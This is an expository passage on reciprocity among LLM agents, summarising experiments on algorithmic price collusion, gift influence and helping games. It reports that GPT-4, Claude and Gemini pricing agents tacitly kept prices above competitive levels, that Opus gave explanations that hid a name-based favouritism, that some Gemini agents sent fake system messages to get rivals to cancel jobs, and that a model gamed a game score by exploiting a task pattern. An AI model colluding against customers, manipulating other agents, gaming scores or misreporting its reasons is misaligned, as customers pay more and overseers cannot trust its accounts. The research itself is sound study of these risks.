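Two shops that both keep their prices high are doing each other a favour, but their customers pay more and have no say in the arrangement.

### When a price cartel holds

Suppose two sellers each earn 10 per period if they compete and 15 if both charge a high price. A seller who undercuts while the other's price is high earns 22. Both follow the harsh rule from the donation game, charging the high price until one of them undercuts and then competing in every later period.

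A seller who keeps the price high earns 15/(1 − δ) in total. A seller who undercuts earns 22 once and 10 in each later period, or 22 + 10δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as good when

15/(1 − δ) ≥ 22 + 10δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 15 ≥ 22 − 12δ, so δ must be at least 7/12, or about 0.58. If πD is the profit from undercutting, πC the profit from colluding and πN the profit from competing, the same steps give

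δ ≥ (πD − πC)/(πD − πN).

This is the same condition as for mutual help, so a cartel can rest on the same rule.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive this threshold and extend it to a market where a seller notices a rival's price cut only with probability ρ. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (πD − πC)/(πD − πC + ρ(πC − πN)).

If sellers notice half of all cuts, the threshold in the example rises from 0.58 to about 0.74 (7/9.5). Secret price cuts weaken a cartel for the same reason that unreported refusals weaken indirect reciprocity.

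### Two GPT-4 sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two LLM agents set prices for 300 periods. Each unit costs a seller 1. Customers choose between two similar products or buy nothing, and a seller that cuts its price attracts more of them. If each seller maximises only its own current profit, both charge 1.47, the competitive price. Prices above this are called supracompetitive. A monopolist selling both products would charge 1.92.

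The demand formula implies that about 94 per cent of customers buy at 1.47 and 73 per cent at 1.92, so a cartel makes some customers pay more and drives others away. Each seller earns 22.3 per period at the competitive price and 33.8 at the monopoly price. A seller who undercuts a rival charging 1.92 earns about 41. By the formula above, the threshold for δ is only about 0.39, so even fairly impatient sellers could sustain this cartel.

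Both agents ran on GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the best price when it was the sole seller. In each period, an agent saw:

- an instruction to maximise the user's long-run profit;
- its unit cost, and an upper limit for sensible prices;
- both sellers' prices, and its own sales and profits, for the last 100 periods;
- the plans and insights that it had written in the previous period.

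The agent explained its reasoning, updated its plans and insights, and set a price. It wasn't told the demand formula or that its rival was also an AI, and the two could not exchange messages.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that both encouraged agents to explore different strategies. The profit prompt repeated the goal of profit and warned against anything that would undermine it. The undercutting prompt suggested risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that a seller usually sells more by pricing below its competitor. The researchers ran each prompt 21 times.

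Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting prompt, prices over the last 50 periods averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. With the profit prompt, they were substantially higher, sometimes above 1.92, and total profits came close to a monopolist's maximum. The undercutting prompt gave agents no new information about demand, since GPT-4 with the profit prompt also answered "yes" in all 20 trials when the researchers asked whether a lower price sells more. When the two kinds of agent competed, the one with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more.

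In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit prompt with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length. Its average price was 1.79, and its average profit was 27.2, a little under halfway from the competitive to the monopoly level. Prices were still high after two years of progress in reasoning, although the newer model made less profit from them.

They also found the effect in auctions. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth v to each, and the higher bidder paid its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to v. When the agents were told in the prompt that lower bids mean lower payments, each agent's profit averaged 0.115v, so the winner paid about 77 per cent of the item's value. When they were told instead that higher bids win more often, profit fell to 0.006v. The outsider here is the auctioneer, who loses nearly a quarter of the revenue under the first prompt.

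### Reciprocity, caution or wording?

High prices alone don't show what rule the sellers follow. Each agent might be ready to respond to a rival's price cut with its own, which would be reciprocity. It might instead keep its price high because it fears a price war that its rival would never start, or because the prompt suggests a high number.

Fish and colleagues searched the agents' plans for signs that they feared price wars. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such plans affect prices, the researchers returned to early periods of finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and let it set a new price. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038, so erasing the insights can't explain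 both results. Planning to avoid price wars therefore raises prices, but only by about 9 per cent of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels.

Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price followed its rival's previous price. A rival's price cut of 1 unit was associated with a cut of 0.10 units in the next period under the profit prompt and 0.02 under the undercutting prompt. They consider this consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. But a tit-for-tat seller would match the full cut, and even a seller with no interest in punishment would lower its price somewhat, because a rival's cut reduces the seller's own most profitable price.

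Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that a seller who cares only about current profit would match 29 to 44 per cent of a rival's price cut in this market, so GPT-4's slope of 0.10 isn't evidence of punishment. The same regression gave a slope of 0.21 for a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, when Tran and Yu made only the current period count, which left it no reason to punish a rival.

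In their own, more direct test, they copy a running market, force one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10 per cent for one period, and compare its rival's next price with the rival's price in the original. If both sellers had been charging 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that also moves to 1.63 has matched the cut in full.

GPT-5.2 was the only one of nine prompted pricing agents that punished by this measure. It matched its rival's price cuts almost exactly, but stopped when only the current period counted. This is the clearest evidence of strategic reciprocity between pricing agents. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only 2 of 8 sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. The sessions were shorter than those of Fish and colleagues, and prices in two of them were still falling at the end. Matching a rival's price can protect a high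 price once both sellers charge it, but it doesn't raise prices to that level.

The smaller models mostly set high prices for a simpler reason: they seem to have picked numbers that looked reasonable. When Tran and Yu multiplied the currency by ten, which leaves the incentives unchanged, most of these models priced differently relative to the competitive price. Some wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16 per cent of their responses but never retaliated.

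Sellers that charge customers the same prices can follow different rules. Tran and Yu trained copies of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against either a tit-for-tat seller or one that kept undercutting. When they played against their own copies, both kinds of agent settled on prices of about twice the unit cost and earned roughly 1.5 times the competitive profit. Those trained against tit-for-tat ignored a 10 per cent cut, so a rival could profit by undercutting them. Those trained against the undercutter had learned to match cuts, and in four of nine training runs this made a 10 per cent cut unprofitable. A new competitor might therefore break up a pair of the first kind but be deterred by a pair of the second.

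*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) found that Q-learning agents, an older kind of pricing algorithm that learns by trial and error, start the same price war after a rival raises its price as after a rival cuts it. Even a strong reaction to a price cut may therefore not be retaliation for the cut, so a test for reciprocity should force price rises as well as cuts.

Varying how much agents are told to value the future is another way to tell the explanations apart. Keppo and colleagues ran pairs of agents on a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and stated the discount factor δ in the prompt. Two agents with δ = 0.95 settled on a price of 1.80, while two with δ = 0 settled on the competitive price of 1.47. A strong reciprocator would have returned its rival's restraint in both cases, so the high prices reflect strategic reciprocity at most.

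When Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 a vaguer instruction, that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, prices stayed at 1.69, but the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. Keeping prices unchanged isn't a mistake in itself, because mild impatience shouldn't break a cartel with a threshold of 0.39. The extra talk of price wars is harder to explain by calculation. Fish and colleagues suggest that mentioning the future, even to play it down, may have made the model consider it more.

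### Newer models and mixed markets

Economists often report results on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, used it to compare nine models in markets where every seller ran the same model. These are six of them:

| Model | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
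| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 |

The three commercial models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, earned more than competing sellers would, while most of the small open models earned less. Adding a third seller cut the commercial models' scores by roughly half or more. Each three-seller score is an average of only six runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs varied widely.

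Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, studied four sellers and mixed models from different companies, using each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as its settings allowed. In this market the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Each row averages 20 runs:

| Sellers | Average price | Profit score |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 |
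| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

Gemini and Claude together came closest to the monopoly profit, so mixing models does not guarantee competition. The market with one of each model was nearly competitive on average. However, none of the seven differences tested between mixed and single-model markets remains significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

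The four GPT sellers' prices rose above the monopoly level, so customers paid more than a cartel would charge and the sellers earned less than they would have by competing. This wasn't effective collusion, though an authority that looked only at prices would mistake it for the most successful cartel in the table.

Retaliation was rare in these markets once prices had settled. Gemini and Claude lowered their prices after about half of all new undercuts in the first 30 periods, but after only about a fifth in later periods. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and settled highest, so rivals could price slightly below it and take its customers. DeepSeek earned the most in mixed markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini resembles an unconditional helper in the donation game, because it kept the price high for everyone and earned less than the sellers who followed it.

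Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in both studies. It scored 0.19 with three sellers in Lee and Park's experiment and 0.79 with four in Lee's, although collusion is usually thought to get harder as the number of sellers grows. Lee's agents saw 20 past periods and their own earlier plans, while Lee and Park's agents saw only the previous prices and a running total of profit. Lee also measured only the last 50 periods, by which time most Claude markets had settled. The setting may therefore affect collusion as much as the model does.

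Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested this by varying how a seller uses its model. The sellers offered identical goods and the cheaper one took every customer, so competition should have driven prices almost down to cost. Agents that saw the raw history of both sellers' prices and set one price per period kept prices high. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits and chose probabilities for different prices every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price. When agents using different methods competed, one sometimes posted a high price while the other learned to stay just below it, and both prices remained above cost.

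Keppo and colleagues found that differences between sellers often weakened collusion. Two patient agents with equal information priced 22 per cent above the competitive level. Pairing a patient agent with one that ignored the future reduced the markup to 10 per cent, and hiding the rival's past prices from one agent reduced it to 7 per cent. A difference in model size had little effect, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

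They also report that prices were 36 per cent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. These percentages are too low because they all use the two-seller competitive price of 1.47, and the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. Measured against Lee's four-seller benchmark of 1.33, four agents charging 1.63 were 23 per cent above the competitive price, about the same markup as with two agents. But the four agents were further from the monopoly price than two agents were. Five agents never settled on a price.

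### A small gift at someone else's expense

A seller can also win business by doing a favour for the person who chooses the supplier. *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2012) studied this with students in Munich. A decision maker received a fixed wage of 20 tokens to choose between two producers' products for a client. Each product was a lottery with two equally likely payoffs, so the expected values were easy to compare. The chosen producer earned 16 tokens and the other earned nothing.

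In each round, one producer could keep an extra token or give it to the decision maker, who then received two tokens. The experimenters removed the usual reasons for reciprocating. The producer decided before learning what the products were, so the gift could not signal quality. Players changed partners after every round, and producers never learned which product the decision maker had picked.

Without gifts, decision makers chose the products that clients preferred. With gifts, they favoured the giver:

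- After a gift, decision makers chose the giver's product 68 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent when gifts were impossible.
- When the producer kept the token, the share fell to 21 per cent.
- When the giver's product was worth 6 tokens less on average, almost half still chose it after a gift, compared with fewer than 10 per cent when gifts were impossible.

In the last case, a gift worth 2 tokens cost the client 6. When decision makers bought for themselves, the gift had a smaller effect, and no effect if the giver's product was much worse. Unlike strong reciprocators, these decision makers repaid gifts mostly when someone else bore the cost.

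Malmendier and Schmidt argue that a gift creates a bond with the giver and an obligation to repay, whatever the giver's motive, which is close to Mauss's view. Decision makers knew that producers gave in order to influence them. Telling clients about the gift and the choice made no difference. Tripling the gift reduced its effect, and decision makers chose the giver's product 50 per cent of the time. This may be because they expected a producer to hand over something so valuable. Giving decision makers a share of the client's profit weakened the influence of gifts, but clients offered one in only 30 per cent of cases.

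These figures come from a working paper with 356 participants. The American Economic Association's summary, *You owe me* (2017), reports that the published experiment involved 740 students and also found that larger gifts worked less well. The journal version, Malmendier and Schmidt (2017), concludes that disclosure rules and limits on the size of gifts may not work.

### Gifts and favours between agents

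An LLM agent that buys for its owner is always in the decision maker's position, because the owner pays for any favour the agent returns. But there is little direct evidence on whether gifts sway such agents. The pricing experiments above gave sellers no way to pay one another, and a model has no wage or possessions that a gift could obviously add to.

The closest test is *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), in which LLM agents made audit judgements while someone pressed them to change an estimate. Some messages added an inducement, such as a hint of a job from the client's chief financial officer. Compared with a neutral message of similar length and form, the inducement reduced the shift towards the requested estimate in all twelve settings, and the reduction was significant in seven. In eleven settings, it also made agents more likely to report the matter to someone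 else.

This is encouraging for audits, but it doesn't show how agents respond to gifts. A job offer in return for a favourable estimate is close to a bribe, and auditing standards set out how auditors should respond to one. Malmendier and Schmidt's gift had no conditions and arrived before the choice, so an agent would have much less reason to be suspicious. *TourMart* (2026) proposes an audit of commission steering by LLM travel agents, but a commission is also conditional, since it is payment for a particular sale.

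Evidence on mutual favourable reviews is just as thin. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, two agents praised each other and accused the rest, but the researchers had set them up to collude. A better test would hold the quality of two agents' work constant, let one rate the other first, and measure whether a flattering rating leads to a flattering one in return. The outsiders would be the people who rely on the ratings. For purchases, an experimenter could copy the Munich design with a gift the agent can use on its task, such as extra searches or a larger computing budget. It is worth including a seller who could have given a gift but didn't, because that was enough to put people off the better product in the Munich experiment.

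### Wanting cooperation but not collusion

People want agents that return help, keep agreements and forgive mistakes, but the same habits also help sustain a cartel. The profits of 22, 15 and 10 could also be the payoffs for two farmers who share the work of clearing a ditch. An agent that sees only its own and its partner's payoffs can't tell price collusion from this kind of cooperation, because those payoffs don't include the customers' losses.

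Some ways of preventing collusion would also weaken helpful cooperation. Less patient agents are less likely to sustain a cartel, but the farmers' arrangement needs patience too. Hiding rivals' prices makes undercutting harder to detect, but hiding how agents have treated others removes the information that indirect reciprocity needs. Such restrictions make more sense for particular markets than as general features of an agent.

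Another option is to tell agents not to collude, but the evidence on whether this works is mixed. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied pairs of firms that set quantities instead of prices. According to Lee, a ban in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did. But Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion. A ban also requires the agent to recognise that it is colluding. ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead a user to collude on prices, yet agents running on GPT-4 had kept prices high without being told to.

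Reading the agents' reasoning helps only if the reader knows that talk of cooperation, which would be reassuring in a shared project, can be a sign of price collusion in a market. Lee and Park found that the most collusive model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, openly stated its intention to cooperate and priced accordingly. In Lee's markets, Claude and Gemini wrote about cooperating or coordinating in roughly half of all periods.

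The law also offers limited help. Competition law mainly targets agreements between people, and these agents reached high prices without making one. Blaming whichever seller raises the price would often mean blaming the one that gains least, as Gemini's results show. The agents' owners share in the profits, so they have little reason to demand agents that compete.

An agent that serves people's interests would need to consider whether its cooperation harms others. Experimenters could test this with two games that give the players identical payoffs. In one, cooperation harms nobody else, and in the other, it raises prices for customers. An agent that cooperates equally in both games is ignoring the customers. One that refuses in both may be safe to put in charge of prices, but it would be a poor partner for the farmer.

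## Help without repayment

Some LLM agents help partners that have done nothing for them and can do nothing in return. This isn't reciprocity, since even a strong reciprocator helps only in response to an earlier kindness. It can still look like reciprocity in an experiment, because an agent that helps everyone also helps those who have been kind to it.

### Paying to warn another agent

Malenfant built the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game to measure what an agent will give up to protect another. (Moral hazard is the economists' term for the problem that arises when effort is costly and others can't easily observe it.) In the main version, two agents each have a list of options with published values. One option on each list is dangerous, and only the other agent can find out which. It is always the option with the highest published value, so an agent that simply picks the best-looking option will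 choose it. The game has three main steps:

1. Each agent either answers a question of its own, which earns 0.35 if the answer is correct, or pays a cost k to look up the other agent's dangerous option.
2. An agent that paid can post an anonymous warning on a shared board.
3. Each agent reads the board and picks from its own list. Picking the best safe option earns 0.15. If both agents do so, they also share a team reward of 1.

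To isolate the decision to help, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script and varied the tested agent's share of the team reward, α. The script ensured that the tested agent would make the right final choice whatever it did, and that the team would succeed only if the agent paid for the lookup. The agent therefore earns:

pay for the lookup: 0.15 + α − k

answer its own question: 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.50

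Paying is at least as good when 0.15 + α − k ≥ 0.50, so the break-even share is

α* = 0.35 + k.

If the lookup costs 0.10, the break-even share is 0.45. An agent whose share is only 0.30 earns 0.35 by paying for the lookup and 0.50 by answering its own question, so helping costs it 0.15. Its partner gains 0.85, made up of 0.15 for a safe choice and 0.70 of the team reward. In donation game terms, the cost c is 0.15 and the benefit b is 0.85. A selfish agent refuses to help, although helping would raise the pair's combined payoff by 0.70.

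OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra all switched from refusing to helping close to the break-even share. The table shows the gap between each model's switching point and α*, averaged over nine lookup costs, and how often the model helped near that point.

| Model | Average gap | Helping loses 0.05 | Helping breaks even | Helping gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
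| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |

Anthropic's Fable 5 had no switching point, because it helped in 97.9 per cent of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff. Opus helped in 46.3 per cent of such decisions. Both models answered every comprehension question correctly, so neither had misread the payoffs. In their written reasons, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first.

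Opus's two figures are consistent only if it helped more often when helping lost it more than 0.05. The partner also gained more in those cases, because a lower share for Opus meant a higher share for the partner. That larger gain could explain why Opus did not help less often when it lost more, as might be expected of an agent that weighed its own loss against its concern for the partner.

These results don't prove that the help was unconditional. The scripted partner always looked up the danger on the tested agent's list, so a strong reciprocator that expected this would also have helped. A version with an unhelpful partner would show whether Fable 5 was repaying help or would have helped anyway.

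### Why Fable 5 stopped helping in the full game

Fable 5 behaved very differently with a live partner and equal shares, making the lookup in 55.6 per cent of cases when it was free, 5.6 per cent when it cost 0.15 and none when it cost 0.40. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused to help at a loss in the scripted test, but here it made the lookup in 98.9 per cent of cases at a cost of 0.15 and 70 per cent at 0.30.

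One difference is that a live partner may not help. The team succeeds only if both agents pay, so an agent that expects its partner to pay with probability p gains p × 0.50 on average by paying and gives up 0.35 + k. Paying is therefore worthwhile only if

p ≥ (0.35 + k)/0.50.

The required probability is 0.70 when the lookup is free and 0.90 when it costs 0.10. At 0.15, the agent has to be certain, and at higher costs even certainty isn't enough. Fable 5 almost completely stopped at 0.15, as one would expect from a cautious player looking after its own payoff. Sol's behaviour was closer to maximising the pair's total, since two agents that both pay earn more than two that both refuse as long as the cost is below 0.30.

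In the full game, an agent must also post a properly formatted warning after paying, and its partner must use it. At a cost of 0.10, Fable 5 paid for the lookup 26.7 per cent of the time, but its rate of successful information transfer was only 2.2 per cent. Its teams never succeeded at any of the costs tested. Fable 5 may have doubted its partner, struggled with the format or reacted to the different description of the payoffs, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

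A team's success doesn't prove that its members helped each other, either. Malenfant also had models improve their own prompts using scores from earlier games. With the new prompts, the team success of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 rose from 22 to 100 per cent, while its lookups fell from 51 to 0.3 per cent. The model had found that the option with the highest value was always the dangerous one, so no agent needed a warning. When Malenfant made the option with the lowest value dangerous instead, success with the same prompts fell to zero.

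### Regard for another model's welfare

Helping in everyday work is harder to reduce to points. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested five models in seven such settings. Welfare regard, as Cassel and colleagues define it, is a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm another being for its own sake. Their tests measure only apparent regard, because an agent can act considerately for other reasons. The table gives rates for six of the settings, in per cent:

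| Considerate act | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up its own computing jobs so that a coworker's can run (share of jobs) | 19 | 18 | 16 | 23 | 34 |
| Giving a coworker capacity for software tests | 36 | 98 | 86 | 95 | 88 |
| Giving a coworker part of a purchasing budget | 26 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 19 |
| Comforting a subordinate agent after a reviewer insults it | 69 | 34 | 45 | 16 | 1 |
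| Stepping into an abusive conversation | 68 | 56 | 62 | 24 | 97 |
| Consoling or praising a peer that is failing at a proof | 15 | 30 | 22 | 5 | 0 |

In the seventh setting, models designed experiments on other models. Opus protected the subject, for example by giving it a way to end the session, in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 20 per cent for Kimi. Across all seven settings, Opus showed regard 38 per cent of the time and the other models between 27 and 32 per cent.

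Results differed greatly between settings, which these averages don't show. Grok intervened in abusive conversations almost every time but hardly ever comforted its own subordinate. Its zero in the last row is probably due to a malfunction, since it got stuck posting idle status messages.

The test-capacity and budget settings are the most useful for studying reciprocity, because the recipient had nothing to give back. The trade-offs in the two settings were also similar. A giver of test capacity gave up the equivalent of one and a half of its six batches, which let the recipient run all twelve of its own. A giver of $1,987 gave up at least one of its six purchases, and the recipient could then make all eight of its own. Yet GPT-5.5 gave in 95 per cent of the capacity sessions and 3 per cent of the budget sessions.

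The instructions are the most likely reason. In the budget setting, the prompt told agents to complete their assigned purchases, and GPT-5.5 kept replying that a transfer would prevent this. In the capacity setting, the prompt told them only to do what the situation called for. Cassel and colleagues also varied Opus's role description in the capacity setting. Opus almost always gave when its role included allocating capacity for everyone, and almost never when it was responsible for its own service.

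### What made Opus help more

As a monitor of conversations between other agents, Opus could step in when one agent abused another, but this could leave other conversations unreviewed. In three of the six conversations tested, Opus always stepped in when zero or one conversation would go unreviewed. The rate fell to 68 per cent at ten unreviewed conversations, 48 per cent at thirty and 18 per cent at two hundred. In the other three, Opus stepped in at least 80 per cent of the time at every number tested. The decline isn't a sign of selfishness, because stepping in disadvantaged the unreviewed conversations and not Opus.

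In another test, Opus had to choose between finishing its own task and replying to an agent that was stuck on a proof. Opus replied in only 3 of 450 decisions when the agent's message expressed no, mild or moderate distress. It replied 95 per cent of the time when the agent wrote that it had been stuck for hours and was getting frustrated, and every time when the agent also described itself as exhausted and demoralized.

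Those messages also described a greater need for help. The moderate message ended with the agent regrouping, which suggests it had a next step, while the more distressed agents doubted they could finish at all. Opus may have been responding to the need rather than the emotion. The test also gave Opus a single message and required a decision. In the live version, Opus had to notice the other agent's posts on a forum while working, and it offered to help in only 3 per cent of sessions.

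Cassel and colleagues asked Opus to design potentially distressing or deceptive experiments on 66 open-weight models, which ranged from 0.27 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Opus voiced concern more often when the subject was larger (rank correlation 0.86, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly). Knowing a model's measured ability as well as its size did not improve predictions of how often Opus voiced concern. In one case Opus reasoned that "lying to a 0.5B parameter model isn't a meaningful ethical issue".

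**Family.** Opus showed regard in 48 per cent of cases when the recipient was another Claude model and 36 per cent when it wasn't. The gap was widest for test capacity, which Opus gave to another Opus in 75 per cent of sessions and to other models in 26 per cent. To find out whether the recipient's behaviour or its name mattered, the researchers swapped the names in the budget setting. Opus then gave at these rates:

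| Recipient's actual model | Opus sees the name Opus 4.8 | Opus sees the name GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 59% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 26% |

Whether Opus gave help depended a lot on the recipient's name and almost not at all on which model the recipient actually was. Opus usually said that giving to agents labelled as Claude was efficient, and that it refused others because it needed to focus on its task, though the numbers were the same in both cases. A reader could not tell from these explanations that the name had mattered.

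Only some models favoured their own kind. Gemini offered help with the proof to another Gemini in 60 per cent of sessions and to other models in 21 per cent, but Grok gave less help to other Groks than to other models, partly because the Groks seldom asked. In the abusive conversations, Opus at first seemed to protect agents with its own name more often than others, but a larger repeat of the experiment found almost no difference.

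### Possible explanations

i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) describes a more dramatic case, in which AI agents in a cybersecurity experiment pooled their findings and some gave up their own runs to benefit the group. Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, suggests three possible causes: training to be helpful and agreeable, which could leave agents open to persuasion; imitation of cooperation and self-sacrifice in human texts; and training that rewards a group for a shared result. Cassel and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence on each, although they weren't designed to choose between them.

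Trained helpfulness would explain why asking matters. In the computing-jobs setting, Grok recipients asked for resources in only 23 per cent of sessions, while the other models asked in at least 86 per cent, and Grok received the least. But an agent trained to be helpful also tries to satisfy whoever gave it the task. If that person assigned it a shopping list, helpfulness could lead it to refuse a coworker, as GPT-5.5 did. This would explain the strong effect of instructions, but not Opus's response to a name.

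Imitation of human texts fits the name effect better, since people often favour their own group. It also fits the response to despair, and perhaps the greater concern for larger models. But human writing contains examples of almost every way to treat a stranger, so imitation could account for nearly any result. All five models presumably learned from a lot of similar text, yet their rates of comforting a subordinate ranged from 1 to 69 per cent. Later training or the models' instructions must account for much of that range.

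Persuasion is probably not the main cause of this help, because more pressure did not consistently bring more of it. GPT-5.5 gave the same refusal turn after turn while the requests became more insistent. In the computing-jobs setting, some Gemini recipients sent fake system messages ordering the other agent to cancel its jobs, and the targets generally recognized them as fake. One Opus agent changed its mind about the budget after the recipient corrected its arithmetic, but this was a reasonable response to a correct argument. In Malenfant's scripted test, Fable 5 helped without being persuaded. Persuasion may still explain individual sacrifices, especially where many agents urge the same thing.

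Training on shared rewards could teach an agent to accept a loss if its group gains. Such an agent should be most likely to help teammates, and Opus sometimes described another Claude as working towards the same goal, or even as itself. An agent could also learn to help without group training, by reasoning about copies of itself. If two agents run on the same model and will decide alike, a policy of helping benefits each of them when it needs help. A developer could distinguish these explanations by comparing versions of a model from before and after group training.

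The helping model may also have genuine concern for the other model's welfare, but Cassel and colleagues say they lack strong evidence for this. Such concern would lead a model to help more when helping requires little sacrifice and the other model's distress is high, but not to help the same agent less because it has a different name.

### How unconditional help feeds free riders

Whatever its cause, help that ignores the recipient's conduct can be exploited. In Malenfant's full game, with equal shares and a lookup cost of 0.20, the payoffs are as follows, with the agent's payoff first:

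| | Partner pays | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 0.45, 0.45 | −0.20, 0.50 |
| Agent refuses | 0.50, −0.20 | 0.35, 0.35 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the agent always pays, its partner earns 0.50 a round by refusing and 0.45 by paying, so the partner gains from free riding however long the game lasts. If the agent instead stops paying for good after one refusal, the partner gains 0.05 once and loses 0.10 in every later round. By the earlier formula, paying is then worthwhile for the partner when

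δ ≥ (0.50 − 0.45)/(0.50 − 0.35) = 1/3.

At a lookup cost of 0.10, a partner of the unconditional helper earns 0.55 by accepting that cost and 0.50 by refusing, so it has no incentive to free ride unless the cost exceeds 0.15. In a larger population, an unconditional helper can also harm third parties, as indiscriminate givers do in reputation theory, because its help sustains free riders.

Opus's selective help offers some protection against free riders, but it depends on how desperate a message sounds and which model the recipient appears to be, and a free rider could fake both. In the name-swapping test, GPT-5.5 was roughly twice as likely to receive money when it appeared as Opus. The experimenters controlled the names, but agents on an open network might be able to choose their own.

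Free riding matters less when both agents work for the same owner. A department that gives up one purchase to gain eight is probably better off, even if one of its agents does all the giving. An owner has much more to lose from free riding when its agent deals with other companies' agents.

### Separating unconditional help from reciprocity

Adding one round to the budget setting could make it a test of reciprocity. In the first round, the partner would hold the money and the tested agent would need it. The partner would either give at a cost to itself, refuse although it could afford to give, or have nothing to spare. In the second round, the roles would reverse, and the prompt would state that this round was the last and that nobody else would learn of the decision. The partner's name, request and need would be the same in all three cases.

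| Type of agent | Partner gave | Partner had nothing to give | Partner refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional helper | Gives | Gives | Gives |
| Strong reciprocator | Gives more often | Baseline | Gives less often |
| Strategic reciprocator | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

The middle column shows how often the agent gives when it has nothing to repay or punish. A second version with more rounds to come would identify strategic reciprocators, which should start to repay gifts when doing so could bring them future help. The experimenter would also need to vary the instructions, because an agent told to finish its own list might refuse in all three cases.

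## Stronger reasoning, contracts and the need for reciprocity

Fable 5 sometimes gave up points to protect a partner, but many reasoning models in the earlier experiments helped only when they stood to gain. Some researchers blame reasoning itself, because a model that works through its options is likely to notice that it can gain more by free riding. If they are right, more capable agents may need contracts or other outside support in situations where people rely on reciprocity.

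### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested this with a one-shot public goods game, in which four players each decide whether to contribute to a pool that is doubled and split equally among them. GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly, but in 33 per cent when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. GPT-4o had written the steps itself, and one shorter example of such steps ended with a reminder to ensure self-interest. Part of the drop may therefore come from the content of the steps.

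They also compared chat models with reasoning models from the same developers. These are the numbers of trials, out of 100, in which each model cooperated:

| Chat model and reasoning counterpart | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |

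The difference was huge for OpenAI and Google but small for Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 seldom cooperated even without reasoning.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in a longer game. Seven agents received 20 tokens in each of 15 rounds and chose how many to contribute. The program increased the contributions by 60 per cent and divided them equally. In each round, agents also chose to join either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or a group without sanctions. Spending 1 token on punishment took 3 from the target. If everyone contributed everything, each agent earned 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

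The four chat models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and the reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. People in the original experiment contributed 18.3. OpenAI's o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer 69 per cent of the time, and no chat model ever gave that few.

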